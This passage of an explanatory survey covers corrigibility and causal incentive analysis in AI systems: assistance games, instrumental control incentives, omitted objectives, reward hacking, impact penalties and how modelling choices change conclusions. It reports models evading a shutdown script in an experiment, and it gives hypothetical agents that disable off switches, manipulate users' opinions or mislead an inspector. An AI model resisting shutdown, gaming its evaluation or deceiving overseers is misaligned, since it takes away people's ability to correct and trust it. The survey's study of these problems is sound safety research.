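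Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss to a user who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the user more information or the assistant less can, counterintuitively, make the assistant defer less often. Letting them communicate over a limited channel can have the same effect. So designers can't assume that a better-informed overseer will keep more control.

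Work on assistance games has since moved beyond such small examples. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant in a setting with about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier studies used about ten reward parameters or fewer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this as the first scalable approach, and separately considers when to apply limited human oversight.

Learning what someone wants from what they do remains difficult at scale. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that arises when every action that is best for the human's true goal is also best for some other goal. Suppose the assistant initially considers two goals equally likely. One action is best for the true goal, and that action and a second one are equally good for the alternative. A perfectly rational human with the true goal always takes the first action, while one with the alternative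 goal takes it half the time. Seeing that action therefore raises the assistant's confidence in the true goal only to 2/3. The paper treats this as a source of incorrigibility because the assistant may then act on the wrong goal.

Two other recent papers constrain shutdown behaviour directly instead of relying on shared utility to produce it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that the agent's best option never be to block a shutdown that is called for or to cause one that is not. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) penalises any first move that permanently removes future options.

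### Harmless competence or a hazard

One view is that these incentives simply reflect competence, since an agent that couldn't benefit from money, information or continuing to run would be of little use to anybody. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related argument in reply to the claim that AI systems will resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. He argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that what helps with one may not serve them all together. He adds that resisting shutdown isn't always undesirable, and that most goals that include human welfare would count strongly against causing a catastrophe.

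Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. This suggests that most of the resistance was a means to finishing the assigned task and disappeared once the models knew what the user wanted. However, Thorstad points out that nothing important was at stake in the experiment.

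On the opposing view, a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on the agent's having the right values, because it exists for the cases in which every other safeguard has failed. Carey argues that a value-learning system is corrigible only if its designers make no serious mistakes in its prior or its reward function, and that this would take extreme foresight. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, supports the worry. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the button. An agent that shares its principal's utility function meets this condition unless the principal values being obeyed for its own sake. Thorstad thinks that agents could be more like his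 dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a small error. Suppose U_A and U_P never differ by more than ε for any outcome. Then the policy of an agent that maximizes U_A falls short of the principal's best available policy by at most 2ε, as measured by U_P. This is because the agent's policy scores at least as well by U_A, and switching from U_A to U_P changes each policy's score by at most ε. If the errors are small in this sense and the agent's beliefs are correct, the principal need not fear the agent's incentives to acquire money or computing power.

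But a small error in writing a utility function can greatly change the value it gives some outcomes. Carey's faulty system differs from a working one by a single sign, and it values the worst outcome at 54 instead of −50. The bound then allows a loss of 208, which is too large to be reassuring. The bound also doesn't cover errors in beliefs, which are what made the manipulative chatbot harmful.

Acquiring more means lets an agent do more good or more harm. Suppose an agent can produce outcomes worth between −10 and 10 to its principal, and extra computing power widens that range to between −1,000 and 100. An agent that shares the principal's utility function would use the extra power to gain the principal another 90. A faulty agent, with the sign of that function reversed, would use it to cause a further loss of 990. Both have the same ICI on computing power. If the principal can't tell which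 agent it has, and can't stop a faulty one, the extra power is worth having only if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 12. If the principal can reliably shut a faulty agent down before it does any harm, the extra power is worth having unless a fault is certain. The incentive to gain computing power is therefore much less worrying in an agent that would obey a command to stop, but the list of incentives doesn't show whether an agent would obey.

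## Harm to what the principal values without any incentive

The valued-variables test doesn't require an agent to have an incentive on everything its principal values, and it doesn't count changes that don't affect the agent's utility. An agent can therefore pass the test while neglecting something its principal cares about, or while damaging it as a side effect.

### Objectives that leave something out

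Suppose an assistant has 10 hours to finish a report. It spends D hours polishing the prose and the rest checking facts. Let Q be the quality of the prose and V how thoroughly the assistant has verified the facts:

Q = D

V = 10 − D

U_P = Q + 3V

U_A = Q

The assistant spends all its time polishing and gets a utility of 10. The principal also gets 10, but would have got 30 if the assistant had spent all its time checking.

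The assistant's utility would fall from 10 to 0 if the prose were only as good as it would be under D = 0, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on Q. It has none on V, because no path runs from V to U_A. The principal values Q for its own sake, so the assistant passes the test on both the narrow and the broad reading of "values". Comparing the directions in which the assistant and the principal want Q to change wouldn't reveal the problem either, since both want better prose.

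If the criterion required an incentive on every valued variable that the agent can affect, this assistant would fail. The agent in the earlier effort example would still pass, because it had an ICI on quality even though it put no effort into it.

The assistant does only limited damage by neglecting fact-checking, because V can't fall below zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when leaving something out of an objective can cause arbitrarily large harm. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the principal's utility is continuous and rises with each of them. Each attribute has a floor, and limited resources prevent them all from being high at once. A robot's objective includes fewer than L of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. The robot gradually changes the world until the objective approaches its highest feasible value.

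Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's score ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers' utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state sets each to 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue plus engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. In their own run of the example, the total rises at first and then drops below where it started. The same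 happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the principal must be compact. Loosely, this means that states far enough away in any direction are either infeasible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete objective and any u, however low, fully optimizing the objective leaves the principal's utility at or below u, as long as the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this isn't guaranteed for at least one incomplete objective.

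The assistant's report shows why the condition matters. Suppose Q and V had no floors and only had to add up to 10. An assistant that maximized Q could then reach Q = 110 and V = −100, which is worth −190 to the principal. But an assistant that maximized V would make the principal better off without limit, so leaving out Q would do no harm. Diminishing returns rule out such cases, because neglecting one attribute eventually harms the principal more than any further gain in another can offset.

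Suppose a diagram has an arrow from the robot's decision to each attribute, but arrows to the robot's utility only from the attributes in its objective. The robot then passes the valued-variables test, no matter how much the principal loses.

The principal can lose something even when the agent cares somewhat about what its evaluation leaves out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. The paper's agent gives weight λ to its evaluation and 1 − λ to the principal's actual objective. If each kind of work has diminishing returns, the agent never puts more effort into unevaluated work than the principal would want, and the principal always loses something.

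For example, let each kind of quality in the report equal the square root of the hours spent on it, and let the principal again value verification three times as much as prose. The best division of 10 hours is 1 on prose and 9 on verification, which is worth 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 to the principal. Suppose the evaluation covers only prose, at the principal's weight of 1, and λ is one half. The agent then gives prose a weight of 1 and verification a weight of 1.5. It spends about 3.1 hours on prose and 6.9 on verification, which is worth about 9.65 to the principal.

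Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in a way that needs evaluation. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of these things that is checked falls towards zero. However, their main theorem shows only that there is a loss, not that the loss grows as coverage falls. In their model, an agent that wasn't evaluated at all would divide its effort exactly as the principal wants.

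Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result that doesn't depend on omitted attributes. A designer gives a highly capable agent an objective that scores outcomes and may be wrong in any way. The designer also sets a safety threshold above what the agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective, and no higher than what a policy chosen in ignorance would achieve. For the agent to stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least b/p bits of information about the designer's true preferences. Here b measures the gap between the threshold and the result of optimizing an arbitrary objective, and p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

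Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then b is about 2.3 and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount is prohibitive because they expect safe outcomes to be far rarer than one in a million. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes because most won't be attainable.

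The theorem assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, and that knowing one outcome's value reveals nothing about any other's. The second assumption is hard to accept, since someone who dislikes one blackout will presumably dislike the next. Another version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but one group's value still reveals nothing about another's. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an objective with very little information can be useful if the agent optimizes it only weakly.

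### Side effects of an acceptable goal

In the recommender example, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks it would get if users' opinions had not changed. This removes the path from opinion to utility, but the system can still change opinions.

Suppose the system chooses between two posts. Among users with their original opinions, 60% would click the first and 50% the second. The first post also hardens the opinions of everyone who sees it, while the second doesn't change them. The system shows the first post because those users are more likely to click it. It has no ICI on opinion and doesn't intend to harden anyone's views, since it would make the same choice if opinions were fixed. Its only incentive is to get clicks from unchanged users, so it passes the test if its designers value those clicks. But if the designers count each hardened opinion as a loss of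 0.2, the first post is worth 0.4 to them and the second 0.5.

The redesign does prevent some manipulation. In a discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Koen Holtman describes a system that suggests five posts in a row to a user who may leave at any point. The user clicks each cat post with probability 50%. The user clicks a first panda post with probability only 40%, but then becomes so fond of pandas that they click all the rest. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so a system that maximizes real clicks shows pandas. The redesigned system ignores the change of opinion, calculates only about 0.66 clicks for pandas, and shows cats. It therefore avoids posts that get more clicks only by changing the user, but it can still show posts that are popular anyway and also change the user.

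### When variables share information

Armstrong and Gorman argue that a system can shift a variable systematically even after designers have removed its incentive to control that variable. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive item. The player loses, concludes that the item was responsible, and buys it. To prevent this, the designers reward the system for the purchases it predicts the player would have made if the player's ranking of the items had stayed the same and everything else had changed as usual.

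This works if the choice is between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns from either match that swords are useful. A player who still ranked the two swords equally would buy the cheaper one, so the system gains nothing by showing the expensive one.

Suppose the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace. Players who lose to the mace rank it more highly and also start learning how to use it. The system has no data on players who have learned about the mace without also coming to prefer it, so its data fit two explanations: players buy what they rank highly, or they buy what they know how to use. Under the first explanation, restoring a player's original ranking makes the player buy the longsword. Under the second, restoring it makes no difference, and the system keeps pushing the mace as if there had been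 no redesign.

More data might not help much, because the rare players who separate the two variables may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The system might then base its treatment of every player on this one person.

The example combines two problems. If players buy what they rank highly, the system has made a prediction error, and a correct model would fix it. If they buy what they know how to use, the system has predicted correctly, and the change in ranking is a side effect that better predictions wouldn't prevent.

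A simpler case shows how a side effect can be systematic. Suppose half of all posts are appealing, and that 80% of the appealing posts harden opinions, compared with 20% of the others. A system that picks posts at random hardens opinions half the time. One that picks only appealing posts hardens them 80% of the time, even if opinions have no effect on its utility. The correlation between a post's appeal and its effect on opinions is enough to cause this shift. If appealing posts tended to soften opinions instead, the same system would soften them, so the correlation makes a systematic shift possible but not necessarily harmful.

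The researchers behind the redesign agreed that a system with no control incentive on a variable can still affect it as a side effect. They renamed the incentive an "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because the system can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

### Impact incentives

Carey defines a separate concept, the impact incentive, that includes side effects. The analyst chooses a baseline policy π', a distance δ between values of X, and a threshold c > 0. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

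E[δ(X_π, X_π')] > c

where X_π is the value of X under policy π. In the example of the two posts, let X be 1 if a user's opinion has hardened and 0 otherwise, and let the baseline be to show the harmless post. The optimal policy hardens every user's opinion, so the average distance is 1, and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. X doesn't need a path to utility. If X isn't downstream, no policy can change it. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy can leave X at its baseline value. If both are downstream, suppose the decision is 0 or 1 and X and utility both copy it. The optimal policy then chooses 1, so X differs from its value under a baseline that always chooses 0.

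A model can have an ICI on a variable without an impact incentive, or an impact incentive without an ICI. The first two rows below use the recommender of political posts described earlier, with apolitical posts as the baseline and a threshold of 0.1.

| Example | ICI on opinion | Impact incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts, where agitation adds five clicks | Yes | Yes |
| Political posts, where agitation adds one click | Yes | No |
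| Redesigned system, with click rates of 60% and 50% | No | Yes |
| Redesigned system, with click rates of 50% and 50% | No | No |

In the last row, the system has no impact incentive because showing the harmless post is also optimal, but it may still show the post that hardens opinions.

The graphical criterion for impact rules out very little, because any agent whose decision can affect its utility admits an impact incentive on everything else downstream of that decision. Listing impact incentives instead of ICIs doesn't fix the valued-variables test either. If the designers care about users' opinions, opinion is on their value list, and a system that hardens opinions still passes. The assistant that neglected its fact-checking also passes. It moves V from 10 to 0 compared with a baseline of D = 0, but its principal values V. An impact incentive can alert an analyst to a change, but the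 analyst still has to ask the principal whether the change is good.

### Penalizing change

An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an agent from changing things. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write the agent's reward at each step as

r − β × d(s; s')

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the current state s and a baseline state s', and β sets the strength of the penalty. For the two posts, let d be 1 if a user's opinion hardens and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.2, the first post scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the second 0.5, so the system chooses the harmless one.

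As Carey points out, however, the penalty itself creates an ICI on opinion, which previously had no effect on the system's utility. The system now gains by keeping opinions near the baseline. It scores 0.5, but would score only 0.3 if opinions were what the first post would have made them.

Krakovna and colleagues show how this can go wrong. One of their simulated agents walks past a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it would change the world irreversibly. They call this interference. If the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing all along, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. They call this offsetting.

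One solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, so that the agent is penalized once for each change. The comparison must also include later effects, since a vase placed on a conveyor belt may not break until several steps later.

The choice of distance measure also matters, because a penalty for making the baseline state unreachable is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all possible states. If there are 100 states, all reachable had the agent done nothing, and its action leaves 90 reachable, the penalty is 0.1. Attainable utility replaces states with a set of reward functions and averages how much the action changes the best achievable value of each. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in small simulated worlds. With either measure and the step-by-step baseline,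 agents avoided interference and offsetting, and the penalty depended on how much damage they did. Krakovna and colleagues do not regard this as a complete solution.

These broad measures could help with omitted variables, because nobody has to list everything the principal values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that attainable utility relies on the idea that an action that greatly affects many different objectives is likely to affect the true one too. Its method adjusts the strength of the penalty while the system runs instead of fixing it in advance, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

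A penalty can only preserve what the baseline contains. Suppose the assistant loses 2 points for each unit by which V differs from its baseline value. If the baseline is D = 0, the assistant spends all its time checking and the principal gets 30. If the baseline is D = 5, the assistant keeps D = 5 and the principal gets 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if a robot holds constant every attribute its objective doesn't mention, and the objective correctly values the rest, every gain in the robot's score is an equal gain for the principal, though the gains may be small. To reach the best state in their model, the principal must also keep changing which attributes the objective mentions.

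Measuring impact on opinions also requires knowing what a user would have thought under the baseline. Carey suggests instead comparing the overall distribution of opinions under the two policies, which researchers can measure by experiment. But if users were split evenly between two opinions and the system made everyone switch, the distribution would stay the same and the penalty would be zero.

### No intention or no change

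A principal may object only to an agent using a variable as a means, or to any change in the variable. Carey argues that these objections call for different objectives. For example, the designers of a recommender may welcome users discovering new interests as long as the system isn't manipulating anyone. They should then remove the incentive to influence opinions and let opinions drift. This is reasonable only if unintended changes are unlikely to be harmful (see "Designing objectives that remove unwanted incentives").

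In other cases, the designers know what they want to preserve and care little about what threatens it. In Carey's example, content creators promote political extremism. A recommender with no incentive to influence users' opinions would have no reason to counter the creators, whereas one with an impact penalty could suppress their posts. The penalty's baseline has to describe users without the creators' influence. If it instead describes what would happen without the recommender's intervention, and the creators would have radicalised users anyway, the penalty would discourage the recommender from protecting those users.

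An agent needs some control over a variable to protect it. A recommender that keeps political opinions fixed might hide accurate news because the news would change people's minds. If the designers can't say which changes of mind are legitimate, giving the system a reason to prevent every change may be worse than accepting some drift. Designers who can identify a specific harm, such as recruitment to a violent group, can penalize only that outcome.

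## How the answer depends on the way the model is drawn

Every incentive found so far depends on the diagram used to find it. Two people can draw the same system differently and find different incentives, so an agent could pass the valued-variables test on one diagram and fail it on another. An experiment could show who is right in some of these disagreements, but disagreements that come from choices about what to include and whom to treat as an agent are harder to settle.

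### Same behaviour, different incentives

Suppose a decision D is 0 or 1, and a variable W always equals it. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of writing the agent's utility:

U = W + D

U = 2D

Because W equals D, U = W + D and U = 2D both give a utility of 2 when the agent chooses D = 1 and 0 when it chooses D = 0. The agent therefore chooses 1, and no record of its behaviour under any policy could distinguish the formulas. But only U = W + D has an arrow from W to utility in its diagram. If D stayed at 1 but W took the value it would have had under D = 0, this formula would give 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 2, so there is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on W. U = 2D would still give 2, so it implies no ICI.

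Both versions meet Heckerman and Shachter's 1990s standard for influence diagrams, which requires only that every variable that responds to the decision be downstream of it. Everitt and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the arrows reflect the full causal structure of the environment, so the diagram must correctly predict what would happen if someone intervened on any variable, including W. If someone forced W to 0 while the agent chose 1, one formula would give a utility of 1 and the other would give 2, and only one of them would be right.

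To apply this standard to the recommender, an analyst has to know whether a change in users' opinions would change their clicks if the posts stayed the same. Data from the system's normal operation may not reveal this, especially if opinions closely follow posts. Someone has to change opinions by other means, or know enough about users to predict the result. (This standard is for ICIs, which depend on how the world works, whereas a diagram for intentions should match the agent's beliefs.)

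The direction of an arrow can matter too. Suppose an agent sees a coin W and earns a point for matching it, and another variable Y always equals W. If Y causes W, changing Y also changes what the agent sees, so there is a response incentive on Y. If W causes Y instead, changing Y doesn't affect the agent. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show that response incentives also require the stronger assumption.

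Sometimes no experiment could settle the matter, because W is another name for D. For example, it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the posts were political but "the type of post" were apolitical. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore advises modellers to choose variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. It should also be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it.

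Some situations don't fit a fixed graph. Carey notes that a tree of possible histories may describe them better and suggests developing graphical criteria for such trees.

### The Q-learner

Analysts who agree on how the world works can still disagree about what the agent is maximizing. In an example Carey credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a Q-learning system makes one decision, which affects the next state of the world and, through it, the reward. A Q-learning system learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

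If the analyst models the system as maximizing reward, the next state lies on the path from the decision to utility, so the diagram admits an ICI on it. If the analyst instead treats only the part of the system that compares estimates as the agent, its utility is the estimate, which depends on the current state and the chosen action. The next state is then not on any path to utility, so there is no ICI on it, even though the system itself is the same.

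For example, suppose the recommender has learned from experience that political posts get 5.5 clicks on average and apolitical posts get 4.

| What the analyst takes the system to maximize | Utility of political posts | Utility if opinions were as apolitical posts would leave them | ICI on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 5.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Its own estimate of clicks | 5.5 | 5.5 | No |

In both cases, the system shows everyone political posts and agitates half of its users. If the analyst uses the estimate as the system's utility, the agitation counts as a side effect.

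Carey points out that such a side effect may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective. The estimate for political posts is 5.5 only because agitated users clicked more while the system was learning. If opinions had not affected clicks during training, the estimate would have been 3 and the system would have chosen apolitical posts.

The second model arguably describes the system accurately once training is over, because a system with frozen estimates would go on showing political posts even if agitated users no longer clicked more. The model based on clicks is more useful to designers who are deciding whether to train the system, because they need to know what the system will learn to do.

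### One system predicts and another optimizes

Christiano has also objected that the criteria struggle when one system predicts the world and another optimizes those predictions. Suppose a forecaster estimates the profit from any business plan, and a planner picks the plan with the highest forecast. A plan that misleads a safety inspector is forecast to earn 8, and an honest plan is forecast to earn 5. The planner's utility is the forecast, which doesn't depend on what the inspector ends up believing. The designers score the forecaster on how well it predicts the results of past plans, which the new plan can't affect. Neither system has an ICI on the inspector's beliefs, but together they mislead the inspector whenever this is profitable.

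Christiano argued that the existing criteria, even with easy improvements, miss too many important incentives to provide real assurance. The causal incentives side replied that incentives defined for several agents at once would cover such cases, though this work was unfinished.

Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier version of the objection, which Christiano raised privately in 2019. It concerns actor-critic systems, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor follows the critic's advice. If the analyst treats only the critic as an agent, its utility is the accuracy of its estimates. The state of the world and the reward are not on the path from its advice to its utility, so the analyst finds no ICI on either. Kenton and colleagues agree that this conclusion is wrong, because the system as a whole is trying to influence both.

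Their diagram represents the actor and the critic as two agents with different utilities. The single-agent definition of an ICI doesn't apply to it, and they say a useful replacement should capture the two agents' joint influence. Just adding the second agent to the diagram may not help. Carey notes that if the Q-learner's estimate is modeled as a decision with its own accuracy score, the same variables still satisfy the path criterion.

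A simpler diagram works better here. If the analyst leaves out the critic and draws only action → state → reward, the ICIs on the state and the reward reappear.

### Coarse and fine variables

The level of detail also affects the valued-variables test. The next example uses the warehouse robot that disables its off switch so it can sort parcels every day.

Suppose a single node represents everything about the warehouse at the end of the day, so the diagram is decision → outcome → utility. The outcome is then the only item on the incentive list, and the principal cares about it, so the robot passes. Any agent would pass at this level of detail, even a robot that wanted to burn the warehouse down, because whatever the agent wanted to bring about would be part of the outcome.

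Now suppose the analyst draws separate nodes for the off switch, whether the robot is running, parcels sorted, and damage. The incentive list then includes the switch and whether the robot is running, along with the parcels. The robot fails on the narrow reading of "values", which counts only what the principal values for its own sake. If the analyst adds nodes for the robot's battery, wheels and scanner, the list includes those too. Even a harmless robot that left its switch alone would then fail, because the principal doesn't value these parts for their own sake. On the broad reading, which includes means, both robots pass at every level of detail, because the principal values sorted parcels and the other items on the list are means to them.

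Merging variables can also create a path where none existed. Suppose posts affect users' moods but not their interests, and clicks depend on interests but not on moods. With separate nodes, no path runs from posts through either variable to clicks. If one node called "state of mind" covers both, there is such a path, and the graph can no longer rule out an ICI. (A calculation with the full functions would still find none, because the graph shows only that an ICI is possible.)

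A more detailed model is therefore safer in this case, although a less detailed one gave the better answer for the actor-critic system. Kenton and colleagues recommend choosing variables that matter either as means of influence or for their own sake. Following this advice would give the off switch its own node only if the analyst already suspected that the robot might tamper with it.

### Several decisions

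When an agent makes more than one decision, its incentives at one step can depend on what it does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock whose correct code is 9, 9. The agent chooses two digits and gets a utility of 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. If its first digit is 9, it has an ICI on the second, because changing that digit from 9 to 8 would lower utility from 1 to 0. If its first digit is 8, utility is 0 whatever the second digit is, so it has no ICI on the second.

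Because Carey's definition holds the agent's rules for its other decisions fixed, the incentive at one decision may be present under:

- every policy;
- every optimal policy;
- at least one optimal policy;
- at least one policy of any kind.

Each condition implies the ones below it. In the lock example, the ICI on the second digit is present under every optimal policy but not under every policy. Some variations on the lock distinguish the other cases. Suppose the agent can use a key that opens the lock by itself, instead of choosing a first digit.

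| Version of the lock | Every policy | Every optimal policy | Some optimal policy | Some policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second digit matters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both digits matter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both digits matter, or the agent can use a key worth 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both digits matter, or the agent can use a key worth 2 | No | No | No | Yes |

The conditions for optimal policies suit a fully trained agent. The other conditions also matter to a designer who is worried about what an agent might do during training. In the last version, for example, a fully trained agent always uses the key, but one that hasn't yet learned about the key may still have an ICI on the second digit.

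As with response incentives, the single-decision test can rule out all four kinds at once. If no path runs from the decision through the variable to utility, there is no instrumental control incentive at that decision under any policy.

The analyst also has to choose how much time the diagram covers. Suppose the recommender maximizes total clicks over two days, agitation adds 1.5 clicks a day, and users agitated on the first day stay agitated on the second. Showing apolitical posts on both days brings in 8 clicks per user. Showing political posts on the first day and apolitical posts on the second brings in 3.75 + 4.75 = 8.5, the highest possible total.

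An analyst who drew only the second day would see a system that shows apolitical posts to users whose original opinions it can't affect. If the diagram includes both days, those opinions lie on a path from the first day's posts to the second day's clicks. If the first day's posts had left users as calm as apolitical posts do, the total would have been 3 + 4 = 7, so there is an ICI on the opinions users bring to the second day.

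### Several agents

An ordinary influence diagram describes the decisions of one agent. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that other people or systems can appear in it only as part of the environment, while a multi-agent diagram can also treat an adversary as acting strategically. Such a diagram gives each agent its own decision and utility nodes, and the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

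Carey expects that treating a rival as an agent instead of a chance node would change the results in both directions. It could rule out some incentives that a single-agent diagram allows, because a chance node can behave in any way but an agent won't knowingly act against its own interests. It could also reveal incentives that a single-agent diagram rules out, because one agent's policy can influence another's without any arrow between their decisions.

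Suppose a homeowner decides each night whether to leave a dog in the house. The dog bites burglars but never stops them from taking anything. A burglar can't tell whether the dog is there on a given night, but knows the homeowner's habits. The dog affects only the burglar's utility, and the break-in affects the homeowner's utility. No path runs from the dog to the homeowner's utility, so under the single-agent criterion, there is no ICI on break-ins. Yet a homeowner known to keep the dog at home every night will have fewer break-ins.

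*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework called causal games for such cases. It distinguishes interventions made after the agents have chosen their policies from those made before, so the question "What would happen without the dog?" has two correct answers. If the dog unexpectedly spends one night at the vet, the burglar still stays away, but if the dog moves out for good and the burglar finds out, the burglar's policy changes.

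*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to interventions that only some agents know about, such as when one burglar has heard about the dog and another hasn't. It also represents commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the others choose theirs. However, Carey's thesis leaves a full analysis of incentives with several agents to future work.

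### Finding agents by experiment

The most direct way to address these problems is to find out by experiment which variables are decisions and which are goals. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right. It slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

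The procedure gives each variable a *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mouse's mechanism is its rule for choosing a direction. The mechanisms for its position and for finding the cheese are the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. The experimenters then do the following:

1. They hold all variables and mechanisms fixed except two, vary one of those two, and draw an arrow if the other responds.
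2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, they test whether the response remains when the variable whose mechanism they varied no longer affects anything else. This shows whether that variable matters for its own sake. If finding cheese no longer depends on position, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means.
3. They test whether the response stops when the responding variable no longer affects anything. If the mouse's choice has no effect on where it goes, it has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese.
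4. If an arrow passes both tests, they label the responding variable a decision and the other a utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Changes to a mechanism must last long enough for the agent to learn about them, so a machine learning system generally has to be retrained after each change. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram for the chosen variables under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its direct causes.

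This explains what went wrong with the Q-learner. If the designers change how posts affect opinions and then retrain the system, its estimates change and so may its choice of posts. The training process therefore adapts to how opinions work, but the finished system doesn't, because its estimates are frozen. By this definition, the process and the system together are an agent, but the finished system alone generally isn't. Likewise, if inspectors became impossible to mislead and the designers retrained the forecaster on new results, the planner would choose differently.

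Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to a recommender that maximizes predicted clicks instead of real ones. Everitt and colleagues had concluded from its influence diagram that this recommender has no ICI on users' opinions. But suppose the designers fit the prediction model to past clicks by users whose opinions the posts had already changed. If users reacted to posts differently, the prediction model would differ, and so would the recommender's policy. A model that predicted the clicks of users with unchanged opinions wouldn't have this problem, but both cases have the same influence diagram.

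Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust graph-based incentive criteria only if no mechanism other than an agent's decision rule responds to another mechanism. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases. It fails when designers learn part of the objective from data that the agent's environment has shaped, as they often do in practice.

The procedure can also misidentify agents. If a human and a robot share a utility function, it labels them as one agent. This is awkward for a test of alignment, which has to distinguish the principal from the agent. The procedure would also label the homeowner's decision about the dog as a chance node, because no path leads from that decision to the homeowner's utility.

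Someone must still choose which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this choice with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correct readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
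| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three descriptions are reasonable. But suppose the principal wants correct readings and doesn't care about the thermometer for its own sake. Under the narrow interpretation of the valued-variables test, the designer passes only if the model leaves out the blueprint, because including it puts the thermometer on the incentive list. Carey says the results also depend on which variables the analyst treats as mechanisms, which needs further research.

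### Building larger models

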